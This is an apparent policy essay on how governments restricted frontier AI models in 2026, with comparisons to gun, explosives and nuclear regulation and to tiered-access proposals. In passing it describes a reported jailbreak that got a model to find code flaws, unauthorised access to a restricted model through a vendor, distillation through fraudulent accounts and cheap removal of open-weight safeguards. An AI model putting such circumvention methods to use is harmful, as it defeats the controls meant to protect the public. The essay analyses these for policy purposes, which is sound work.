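The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive led Anthropic to switch off both models.

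According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that nearly all new releases would stop if everyone had to recall models over such narrow jailbreaks.

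Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own safeguards, and officials may have known things they didn't tell the company. A fast, private order also has advantages. Publishing the details of a jailbreak would teach people how to use it, and a hosted model can go back online if the alarm is false. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration's approach, accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too.

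The nationality test is much harder to defend. The directive barred a French criminal but not an American one, though a jailbreak works equally well for both. It also barred foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. The department wrote the rule this way because export law gave it power over what foreigners receive, and no comparable law let it suspend a dangerous model for everyone. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its customers by citizenship, so the directive led it to suspend access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised other developers to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality.

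Fable was back online worldwide by 1 July.

### What an "is informed" letter is for

The government did not publish the directive or name its legal basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly issued it, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* infers from this that the authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of dual-use goods and technology.

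Most export controls are public rules, so a company can look up its product and destination to find out whether it needs a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, even if the public rules don't require one. Exporters call this notice an "is informed" letter. In 2022 and 2025, Nvidia received letters requiring licences to sell certain AI chips to China. The department often uses such letters as a stopgap while it writes a public rule.

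A typical letter covers particular products and buyers, or at most a few countries. The Anthropic directive covered every foreign national in the world and applied to models that had been under no export restrictions the day before. Just Security called that breadth unprecedented.

The legal basis is also doubtful for at least two reasons. First, the power is tied to weapons of mass destruction, while the concern Anthropic described was about software flaws. Officials might have argued that a foreign weapons programme could use Fable in its research, but they published no such finding. Second, a foreigner who uses a hosted model may not receive an export at all. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user receives answers, and the weights stay on the company's computers. Commerce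 Department guidance going back to 2009 treats selling the use of computers over the internet as a service, which is not in itself an export. Export law is also awkward for open-weight models. Someone who downloads one does receive the software, but the rules generally don't apply to software that its developer has already published.

Such a letter is hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people can sue agencies for arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. A company that needs other export licences from the department may also be reluctant to sue it.

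### The preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Anthropic was still working to restore access, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general release quickly. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead.

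The delay lasted only 12 days. OpenAI had received no directive, and the order gave officials no power to hold the model back. They also had not yet finished the framework for covered frontier models, which they completed in August and kept secret.

Outsiders can't tell how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. In June, Latham & Watkins observed that the selection criteria had not yet been developed, and officials published none in August. A bank that wants early access to test its defenses has no published list of conditions to meet. If a rival gets access first, the bank can't find out whether the government preferred the rival, the developer did, or nobody considered the bank's case. The explosives rules, which require a farmer to provide fingerprints and a storage plan, are more demanding in some ways, but the farmer can read them before applying.

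Early access can be worth a lot of money. A security firm that has a new model weeks before its competitors can find flaws that they can't, and sell the fixes. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical political example, in which officials secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and turn down its Democratic counterpart. In another of its examples, a president holds back one company's model and clears a competitor in which his family has invested. The article offers no evidence that either has happened. But secret criteria would make such favoritism hard to detect, and would also make it hard for an honest administration to prove that it had been fair.

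### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but he thinks the order, the directive and the GPT-5.6 preview together amount to one, because the executive now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. OpenAI agreed to the preview after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and Conner thinks other developers will draw the same lesson.

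His description fits GPT-5.6 well. OpenAI wanted to release the model, officials examined it, and the company waited for their approval, which is very close to an ordinary licence. The description fits smaller developers much less well, since there is no public sign that a startup with a modest model needs anyone's permission. Officials also may not have meant the directive as a threat to the industry. Their stated reason for it was the jailbreak, and OpenAI may have cooperated partly because it shared the government's concerns or wanted to keep its defense contract.

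The government's history with Anthropic makes the directive look worse. In February the Department of War had designated the company a "supply chain risk" during their contract dispute, and the two sides were fighting over it in court. Just Security reported speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out. As a remedy, it suggested that the Commerce Department explain the threat, what a developer must do about it, and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. A public rule for all comparable models would have been much harder to mistake for revenge.

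Despite their criticisms, Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic asks for a transparent statutory process, grounded in technical facts. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The administration would presumably reply that a formal licensing law is slower and more burdensome than cooperation, and that the order expressly avoided one. This argument would be more persuasive if companies could decline to cooperate without worrying about receiving a letter from the Commerce Department.

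### Free speech and permission to publish

Even a well-drafted AI licensing law would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require permission before someone can speak. Unlike a gun manufacturer, an AI developer can argue that its software is speech.

Encryption provides the closest precedent, partly because the United States once regulated it as a weapon. Until 1996 many encryption programs were on the Munitions List, the export list that also covers missiles and tanks. When Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who was then a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, the government told him that he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the code was speech and that the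 licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had too much discretion and applicants couldn't get a prompt decision from a court. The full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court could decide. The ruling is therefore not binding, though another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

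It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to AI, and the answer may vary with what a rule restricts:

| What the government restricts | Argument that it is speech | Argument that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a paper on how to build a model | Ordinary scientific writing | Very little |
| Publishing source code | Programmers read code and exchange ideas in it | Code also makes a machine do things |
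| Publishing weights | The developer is sharing the results of research | Nobody can read billions of numbers for their meaning |
| Running a hosted model for customers | Users have a right to receive information, and the developer shapes the answers | A company is selling a service, and no person chose the words |

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case. Higher courts haven't settled the question.

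The government can regulate a model even if it counts as speech. Courts apply a fairly forgiving test to rules that target what a thing does and restrict expression only as a side effect. In 2001 an appeals court applied this test to uphold a ban on posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. A rule that restricts models because they can break into power stations has a good chance of surviving the same test, but one that restricts them because officials dislike their political answers would almost certainly fail. Conner worries that officials could secretly make political demands of this kind as a condition of release, and a court can't easily tell the two kinds of rule apart when the framework is secret.

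Courts also examine a licensing scheme's procedures. Maryland once required theaters to submit each film to a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court ruled that a censor must, within a short, fixed time, either grant the licence or go to court and justify the ban. The Court requires less for permits that have nothing to do with the message, such as those for events in a park, but the standards must still be clear enough to limit officials' discretion, and applicants must be able to have a court review a refusal. If participation became compulsory, the 30-day limit in the June order would help to satisfy either test, but the classified threshold would be a serious problem even under the less strict one.

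Officials can't necessarily avoid these limits by asking instead of ordering. They may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, sought their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to see what the distributors had done. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship, although the commission had no power to ban a book. In 2024 the Court ruled unanimously that the National Rifle Association could sue a New York official who had allegedly pressured insurers to drop the group.

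OpenAI could have made a similar argument about GPT-5.6, but a company that wants a good relationship with the government is unlikely to try. Its customers might have more reason to sue. In 2024 the Court turned away social media users who blamed the government for the removal of their posts, mainly because they couldn't show that official pressure had caused the platforms' decisions. OpenAI's customers would find that easier to show, since the company announced that the government had asked for the delay. They would still have to prove that the request was a threat, and a 12-day delay would end long before a judge could rule.

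National security concerns strengthen the government's case for restricting access, but they don't guarantee that it will win in court. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act's limits on design information to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A court would probably accept a narrow restriction on a model that could guide someone through building a nuclear weapon. A model's general ability to find software flaws is a weaker basis for restriction, because defenders use that ability every day.

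### The bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which could matter if a later administration stopped enforcing the federal rules. Similarly, state laws in about 15 states still keep silencers in the approval process.

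Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would give officials the power to block models, a lawful alternative to export controls. In August, before Trahan revised the bill, Conner described it as an early attempt to deal with the problems he had raised. He said the same of another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The two federal gun laws differ in a similar way, since an ordinary sale can go ahead if the background check goes unanswered, but a machine gun transfer can't go ahead until the application is approved. A backlog lets dangerous models through if the regulator can block models but doesn't have to approve them. If it must approve each one, a backlog delays harmless models, and developers with good connections may get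 reviewed sooner. Requiring approval is also closer to a prior restraint, so the bill would need clear standards and prompt court review more than the others do.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Unlike rules about customers, these provisions would also cover a developer that keeps a model to itself, because evaluators would still be inside the company.

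A regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to the same secretary who issued the June directive. This makes a written standard and a right to go to court more important, because without them the new law would mainly give a firmer legal basis to decisions officials already make informally.

Conner's idea of a congressional override faces a constitutional obstacle. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't reverse an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. Under the Court's reasoning, Congress must pass a bill through both chambers and send it to the president. A president who had restricted a model could veto the bill that lifted the restriction, and Congress would then need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override the veto. An automatic expiry date would work better. If every restriction lapsed after, say, 60 days unless Congress or a court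 extended it, the president would have to persuade one of them it was still necessary.

### What someone can do after a refusal

Weapons law gives people ways to contest a decision, and most of them depend on rules that anyone can read. Someone whom the background check system wrongly refuses, for example, can sue to correct the record. The AI arrangements of 2026 offer much less:

| Decision | Can the applicant read the criteria beforehand? | Must officials give reasons? | Route to a court |
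|---|---|---|---|
| Buying an ordinary gun | Yes, in the statute | On request | Lawsuit to correct an error |
| Explosives permit | Yes, in the statute | Yes, in writing | Federal court, after a hearing |
| The 12 June directive | No | Anthropic received no details | Constitutional claims, or a claim that officials exceeded their powers |
| Release of a covered frontier model | Only participating companies see the framework | No public requirement | Unclear, because the framework is formally voluntary |
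| Becoming a trusted partner | No | No public requirement | None that officials have announced |

The safeguards in weapons law are slow, which is a fair objection to copying them exactly. A rejected explosives applicant can wait months for a hearing because he doesn't have the explosives in the meantime. But hundreds of millions of people may already be using a hosted model when somebody discovers that it is dangerous, and attackers could do a lot of damage before a hearing.

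Nuclear regulation handles a similar problem by holding the hearing after the order. When safety requires it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can immediately suspend a company's licence to use radioactive material. It must state its reasons, and the company can demand a hearing and ask for the suspension to be lifted in the meantime. Under a similar AI law, officials could suspend a model on a Friday evening, give the developer the technical evidence by Monday, and defend the decision before a judge within two weeks. A judge with a security clearance could privately hear any details that would help attackers, while the public would still learn which rule the model had broken.

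## Whether restricted tiers stay restricted

A government can have clear legal authority over a dangerous item and still fail to keep it from the people it worries about. Weapons regulators have faced this problem for about ninety years, and their records are the best guide to how restricted AI capabilities might reach unauthorised users. But the records are incomplete, because police count only what they find and recognise.

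### Registered machine guns

Legally owned machine guns are almost never used in killings. GunCite, an old gun-rights website, lists two homicides since 1934 that may have involved one, both in Ohio. A police officer pleaded guilty in one of them. The site also reports that the criminologist Gary Kleck cited an ATF director who told Congress he knew of fewer than ten crimes committed with legally owned machine guns. Kleck thought those might have been paperwork offenses, such as moving a registered gun to another state without telling ATF.

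These figures come from advocates and from one official's memory, because nobody kept a proper count. *Guns Used in Crime*, a Bureau of Justice Statistics report (Zawitz 1995), explained that no national data collection had detailed information on all the guns used in crimes. Police asked ATF to trace only some of the guns they recovered. In 1994, machine guns fell into an "other" category that made up 0.1 percent of traces, or about 80 guns, and didn't separate registered weapons from illegal ones.

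Still, a rough calculation suggests that homicides with registered machine guns really are rare. Suppose private owners have had 175,000 of these guns for the 40 years since the 1986 freeze, and people have committed ten homicides with them, five times as many as GunCite lists. That is one homicide a year for every 700,000 guns. Americans own perhaps 400 million guns and commit roughly 15,000 gun homicides a year, or one for every 27,000 guns. On these figures, a registered machine gun is about 26 times less likely to be used in a homicide than an average gun.

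It's much less clear that vetting is the reason. Shooting Illustrated's *Old Dominion Leads Country in Machine Gun Ownership* describes most private owners as collectors, who had to pay $10,000 or more per gun even before prices reached their current level. People who spend that much on a traceable collectible are unlikely to use it in a robbery, even without a fingerprint check.

Theft is a bigger leak than misuse by owners. In March 1995, the FBI's file of stolen guns had reports on about 7,700 machine guns and submachine guns, while ATF's register listed just over 240,000 automatic weapons. The first number is about 3 percent of the second, but this isn't a theft rate, because the file had been accumulating reports since 1967 and some of the stolen guns may never have been on the register.

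Silencers could help separate the effect of vetting from that of price. Until October 2026, silencer buyers went through the same federal process as machine gun buyers, but a silencer costs hundreds of dollars instead of tens of thousands. Smoking Gun's *Trump’s ATF Boasts of “Wins”* (2026), published by the gun-control group Everytown, reports that Americans owned 6.4 million silencers in June 2026, compared with about 285,000 in 2010, and that police have begun to recover more of them. Some increase in recoveries is almost inevitable when ownership grows more than twentyfold, and trace tables by type of weapon don't show whether a silencer was registered. A study that matched recovered silencers to the register would test vetting much better than any study of machine guns.

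ATF has also cut its processing time for silencers and short-barreled guns from 143 days to eight. In January, a man registered a potato as a silencer, which suggests that officials don't look very hard at the item, though the check on the buyer may still work well.

### Conversion devices

While the registered stock stayed fixed, criminals found another source of automatic fire in conversion devices, the small parts that the law treats as machine guns in themselves. People often call the versions for pistols switches. ATF counts the devices that police recover and submit for tracing, and it includes them in its wider count of privately made firearms, the homemade weapons often called ghost guns. The annual figures in ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* are:

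| Year | All privately made firearms traced | Conversion devices among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | Not given |
| 2018 | 2,648 | Not given |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 |

Law enforcement recovered nearly nine times as many conversion devices in 2023 as in 2019. The increase is 39-fold if measured from 2020, but that year was unusually low. ATF thinks the rise reflects both more devices and better detection, since it has been teaching police to recognise them. CBS News reported that ATF added a separate category for the devices only in 2023, so some of the growth may come from a change in how officers record them.

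Older figures are hard to connect to this series. LAist reported that ATF counted 814 recovered devices from 2012 to 2016 and 570 percent more over the next five years, which implies about 5,450 from 2017 to 2021. The trace figures for 2019 to 2021 total only 2,348. The two counts almost certainly measure different things, so combining them would produce a false trend.

The newest figures come from individual cities. Chicago police recovered 604 devices in 2024, up from 81 in 2020, according to ATF. Everytown for Gun Safety's *Everytown Releases Annual Crime Gun Recovery Report* (2025) reported more than 1,100 switches recovered in 28 cities in 2024, and a sevenfold rise since 2020 in the 17 cities with five years of data. Those cities chose to share their records and may not be typical, but the increase is hard to dispute.

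There are far fewer known deaths than devices. AmmoLand (2026), a pro-gun outlet, reported that the Crime Prevention Research Center had searched for murders committed with switches from 2021 through most of May 2026 and found 20 incidents in which 43 people died. This total is best read as a minimum, because no federal database records these killings and a search will miss any case where nobody mentioned the device. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, switches would account for well under 1 percent of American murders in that period. The machine gun restrictions have done poorly at keeping switches out of circulation, but most killers still use ordinary guns.

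Many of the devices come from abroad. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, ATF (2025) described foreign companies that mass-produce them, sell them cheaply online and label them as toys or dog tags. Investigators seized more than 350 internet domains that sellers had allegedly used to import switches and silencers from China. ATF has limited power over foreign sellers and relies on customs and postal inspectors to catch the packages. Prosecutors also charged a federally licensed gun dealer in Michigan with importing devices from Russia, so a licence didn't guarantee that the holder would follow the tier's rules.

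### Guns made at home

Recoveries of privately made firearms rose less than 1 percent in 2023, the smallest rise on record, according to The Trace, a news site that covers guns. That total includes conversion devices, recoveries of which nearly doubled. Without them, recoveries of homemade guns fell about 11 percent, from 24,308 in 2022 to 21,674 in 2023. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because another ATF table, which sorts recoveries by type, lists fewer conversion devices than the annual count does.

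An ATF rule that took effect in August 2022 may explain part of this decline. It treats as firearms some of the kits used to make guns at home. Many homemade guns come from such kits, whose main part the seller has left slightly unfinished. Before the rule, sellers had argued that a kit wasn't yet a firearm, so they needed no licence, serial number or background check. Someone whom a dealer would have refused could order one by mail.

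Manufacturers and gun owners sued, and in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2, with Justices Thomas and Alito dissenting. The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, as well as the frame or receiver of a weapon. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one, as when a novelist calls an incomplete manuscript her novel. At least some kits were close enough to complete that the law clearly covered them. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, those kits were enough to defeat the challenge, and the Court left harder cases for later.

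The result looks very different from that of *Cargill*, the bump stock case, which the same Court decided nine months earlier, mainly because the statutes are worded differently. Congress defined a machine gun by how its trigger works but defined a firearm partly by what someone could readily turn it into. The broader definition let ATF respond to a product that the drafters hadn't foreseen in 1968.

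Everytown reports that police recoveries of guns from one large kit maker, Polymer80, fell 43 percent between 2022 and 2024. It credits regulation, lawsuits and its own campaigning. Recoveries of crime guns fell generally over this period, so regulation can't explain the whole drop. Recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose nearly 1,000 percent in five years across 20 large cities, probably from a small base. Printed guns are harder to control because regulators have no kit seller to put pressure on.

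Homemade guns also reach people whom the ordinary tier excludes. ATF knew the holder's age for 39,969 of the privately made firearms traced in 2022 and 2023, and 2,397 of those guns were with someone aged 17 or younger. No licensed dealer could legally have sold those teenagers a handgun. But police submitted 515,121 guns of all kinds for tracing in 2023, and about one in 19 was privately made. Most people who want a gun for a crime still get one that a factory made and a licensed dealer once sold.

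### Losses from authorised holders

Many crime guns come from the police. According to Smoking Gun's *New ATF Data Shows Surge in Ghost Guns, Switches, and Silencers*, 25,414 of the crime guns recovered from 2019 to 2023 had previously been in police custody. They included service weapons, guns stolen from officers, and evidence from earlier cases. More than 3,600 were connected to a homicide or another violent crime. Many departments sell their used guns to dealers in return for a discount on new ones, and ATF has urged them to reconsider.

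Licensed dealers lose guns too, and reported 46,072 stolen between 2017 and 2023. They transferred at least 91.6 million to customers in the same years, so thieves took about one gun for every 2,000 sold. This is a respectable record for an industry with thousands of small shops, but it still put tens of thousands of guns in the hands of criminals. None of these thefts was a failure of buyer background checks, because the guns were stolen from dealers the government had already approved.

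### What purchase permits do to killings

Recoveries of restricted weapons show that some get out of their tier, but not how much worse things would be without the restrictions. To estimate that, researchers compare places that changed their laws with similar places that didn't. The best-known comparisons concern handgun purchase permits in Connecticut and Missouri. A permit law makes buyers apply for approval before going to any seller, so it also covers private sales, which the federal background check does not.

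Connecticut began to require permits in October 1995. Kara Rudolph and colleagues evaluated the law in 2015 with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states whose earlier gun homicide rates had closely followed Connecticut's. They used this mix to estimate what would have happened without the law. Over the first ten years, Connecticut had about 40 percent fewer gun homicides than this estimate. The researchers found no similar fall in homicides by other means, which a general decline in violence should also have reduced.

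Missouri, by contrast, repealed its permit law in August 2007. Daniel Webster and colleagues compared the state's homicide rates before and after the repeal with those of other states, adjusting for factors such as unemployment and policing. They estimated that gun homicides rose by about 23 percent through 2010. They also found that more of the guns Missouri police recovered had been sold recently and inside the state. This suggests how the repeal could have increased killings. If criminals simply ignored permit laws, the repeal shouldn't have changed where their guns came from.

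The main weakness is that each study has only one state that changed its law. Rhode Island made up most of the synthetic Connecticut, so a few unusual years in Rhode Island could look like an effect of Connecticut's permits. When Alexander McCourt and colleagues extended the comparison to 2017, the estimated reduction in Connecticut fell to 28 percent, while the estimated increase in Missouri rose to 47 percent. Missouri also had severe unrest after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson in 2014, which makes changes in the later years harder to attribute to the repeal seven years earlier.

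The research organisation RAND has spent a decade grading this literature. Its final scheduled review draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, and reports increased confidence that permit laws may reduce total and firearm homicides (RAND, 2026). We Are The Mighty, a military news site, reports that RAND grades this evidence as "limited", which is above "inconclusive" but below "moderate" and "supportive". RAND finds "supportive" evidence that raising the minimum purchase age reduces firearm suicides among young people.

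A policy with a large effect can still get a low grade. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that researchers have only 50 states to compare and that outcomes such as firearm homicides are statistically rare, so even a substantial effect can be hard to distinguish from chance. Permits seem more likely than not to save lives, though probably fewer than the first Connecticut estimate suggested. An AI regulator would have even less evidence, because a national access rule leaves no states without the rule for comparison and the harms that worry people most have barely happened.

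### Explosives

The evidence on explosives is thinner. ATF counts thefts and bombings, and it announced in July 2026 that agents had seized about 31,000 illegal explosives since January 2025. A total like this is of little use for judging permits unless it separates stolen dynamite from illegal fireworks and homemade devices.

Individual cases suggest that a bomber can avoid the permit system for commercial explosives by stealing explosives or making them. Before the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, which killed 168 people, the conspirators stole commercial explosives from a Kansas quarry. Stricter storage rules might have stopped the theft. But the conspirators bought the fertilizer for the main charge from a farm supplier, and that required no explosives permit. In 2022, federal agents investigating homemade guns in Ohio also found a completed homemade bomb, according to ATF.

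### Open-weight models close behind

For AI, the nearest equivalent of a homemade gun is an open-weight model that approaches what a restricted one can do. Its developer doesn't have to steal anything, and may publish the model because the developer or its government wants customers. People can then easily avoid the restricted tier.

Estimates of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones depend on what researchers measure. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. In October 2025, Epoch put the average gap at about three months on an index that combines many benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave a more cautious estimate of less than a year. These estimates use different tests, so they don't prove that the gap has steadily closed. They also measure general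 ability. An open-weight model could match a closed model at mathematics within three months but take much longer to match it at breaking into networks, especially if the closed model's developer trained it heavily on security work.

A downloaded model's safeguards don't keep it in its tier, because a user can remove them for a few hundred dollars. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the version the developer released reveals little about the altered copies that other people make. Users may also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which people damaged a model's safety training while adapting it to a harmless task, and standard tests often missed the change.

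The law in *VanDerStok* treats some nearly finished guns as guns. A similar AI rule would judge an open-weight model by what a user could readily turn it into. That is the right approach, but it has to be applied before release. ATF could regulate kits after thousands were in circulation because sellers still had to supply each new customer. Once a model is public, the number of users can keep growing even if its developer stops supplying it.

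Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that open-weight models had not led to widespread catastrophic misuse by July 2025. They warn against treating this as evidence of safety, since earlier models may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe. That is fair, but the record still counts against the view that every open release is likely to lead to disaster.

### Borrowed access and copied answers

People can also gain unauthorised access to a restricted model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. The group reportedly avoided using the model for hacking.

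This case resembles the police guns more than the homemade ones, because the reported weak point was an organisation with legitimate access. A single incident, known to the public mainly because someone talked to a reporter, can't show how often this happens. But it suggests that vetting the customer isn't enough, because Anthropic's contractors, its customers' contractors and anyone who can use their accounts are also part of the tier. Users can also get past the safeguards, and a reported jailbreak was the concern behind the June directive.

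Distillation, which means training a rival model on a restricted model's answers, is slower. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was around 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit on each account would have done little to stop this, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across thousands of accounts.

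Distillation probably transfers some abilities better than others. If classifiers block requests for exploits, a rival can't collect many exploits to train its model on. It can still collect examples of careful reasoning and programming, which may help the model learn to write exploits from other material. Restricting dangerous subjects to a vetted tier therefore makes direct copying harder, but it doesn't stop rivals from copying the general skills those subjects require.

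### Time for defenders, costs for everyone else

OpenAI and Anthropic both defend restricted cyber access partly by arguing that defenders need a head start. How much a head start helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders with a new model fix half of the remaining flaws it can find every three months. If attackers get an equally capable model after six months, a quarter of the flaws are still open. After a year, about 6 percent are. With no restricted period, attackers could use all of them on the first day. In a case like this, a restricted tier can do a lot of good even if everyone knows it will eventually fail.

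A tier can also defeat its own purpose by excluding defenders, who can fix flaws only if they have the model. If it admits a few large companies and turns away the volunteers who maintain widely used software, fewer flaws get fixed in six months. In the same example, if defenders fixed half of the flaws every year instead, about 70 percent would still be open after six months. A restricted cyber tier therefore needs to admit legitimate defenders quickly, even if that causes some leakage.

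Delaying public access helps less with biological threats than with software vulnerabilities, because the human immune system can't be patched like software. A few months might let laboratories improve screening or stockpile treatments, but wouldn't protect people from a virus that nobody has designed yet. If public access to an AI capability carried a 1 percent chance of a pandemic each year, restricting it for six months would still avoid roughly half a percentage point of risk. The following year would be no safer, though, unless people used the time to prepare.

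Critics of gun control often object that restrictions burden only people who obey the law, and the conversion device figures are a good example. A collector with a clean record can't lawfully buy a new machine gun, yet at least 215 of the conversion devices that police recovered from 2019 to 2023 had been in the possession of someone aged 17 or younger. Similarly, a small security firm may wait weeks for approval to use a restricted AI model while a criminal group downloads and uses an unrestricted one.

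This objection is strongest when a close substitute is cheap and easy to find, and weaker as a general claim about restrictions. Recovery figures reflect the people who got around a rule but leave out those who would have bought the item if shops had sold it openly. If shops sold switches legally, police would surely find far more than 5,816 a year. Missouri's experience after 2007 also suggests that some people who misuse guns respond to modest obstacles.

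People who would misuse AI differ in the same way. A state intelligence agency can train its own model or steal one, so an access tier barely affects it. Someone who wants to hurt another person on impulse may give up at the first refusal. Between them are people who would go to some trouble to get access. The tier's value depends mostly on how many of them there are and how much harm they could do, and nobody has good estimates of either.

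### What changes when copying is free

Printed guns are a useful comparison because the file is much easier to copy than the gun is to make. In 2013 the company Defense Distributed posted plans for a 3D-printed pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times within days, and copies stayed online after the State Department ordered the company to take them down. But those downloads didn't lead to 100,000 pistols, because each one still took equipment, time and some patience to make, and the early ones weren't very good.

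An open-weight model is much closer to the file than to the pistol. Running a very large model takes expensive computers, which limits who can use it for now. But people can rent those computers, and one installation can serve thousands of users. Seizing a conversion device takes one off the street, but if police seize a computer with a leaked model on it, every other copy still works.

A good security record has to meet a higher standard for model weights than for guns, because the first leak of weights to be published does most of the damage. Suppose ten developers each have the weights of a dangerous model, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of losing a copy to someone who publishes it. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such leak in three years is about 79 percent. Halving each developer's yearly risk lowers that chance only to 53 percent. With guns, any reduction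 in theft helps roughly in proportion, so halving the number stolen from dealers keeps half of those guns away from thieves.

Unauthorised use of a hosted model is easier to manage than a stolen gun. The company can close the account within minutes, check what the intruder asked for and keep serving everyone else, whereas police may never find a stolen pistol. The weapons evidence is therefore a reasonable guide to vetting customers and supervising the organisations that have access. It is far too optimistic a guide to protecting the model's weights, because a gun shop can lose an occasional gun and still be judged adequate, but a single theft of the weights would defeat the restriction.

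## Where the lines would fall for AI

Researchers have proposed sorting whole AI systems or releases of model weights into tiers, giving defenders access before attackers, and licensing individual users. These choices matter more than the number of tiers because they determine who has to apply for permission.

### The published proposals

Toh and Jain offer the most complete scheme. Their lowest tier, AI for Learning, consists of deliberately limited models for students and the public, with open weights and anonymous use. The middle tier, AI for Exploration, serves researchers, developers and businesses. People might download its weaker models, but they would have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring to use the stronger ones. The top tier, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is for vetted organisations, and its weights never become public.

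A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four axes: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use it (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A declared purpose can raise a system's tier but can't lower it, so a company couldn't get a hacking model into the open tier by calling it a teaching aid. If users can remove a system's safeguards, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence.

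The highest-axis rule rarely misses a dangerous system, but it restricts many harmless ones. Suppose each of the four axes independently has a 50 percent chance of missing a dangerous system. All four will then miss it only about 6 percent of the time. But if each axis also has a 10 percent chance of rating a harmless system too high, about 34 percent of harmless systems will be rated too high on at least one axis.

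The autonomy axis could put low-risk systems in too high a tier. Its scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. Level 3 covers systems that work for long periods with authority to act on the outside world, which includes many coding agents that programmers use every day. Toh and Jain would move such systems toward the top tier even if their capability alone put them in the middle. A regulator could instead let autonomy raise the tier only when the system also has a dangerous skill, since an agent that only renames files poses little threat even if it runs for hours.

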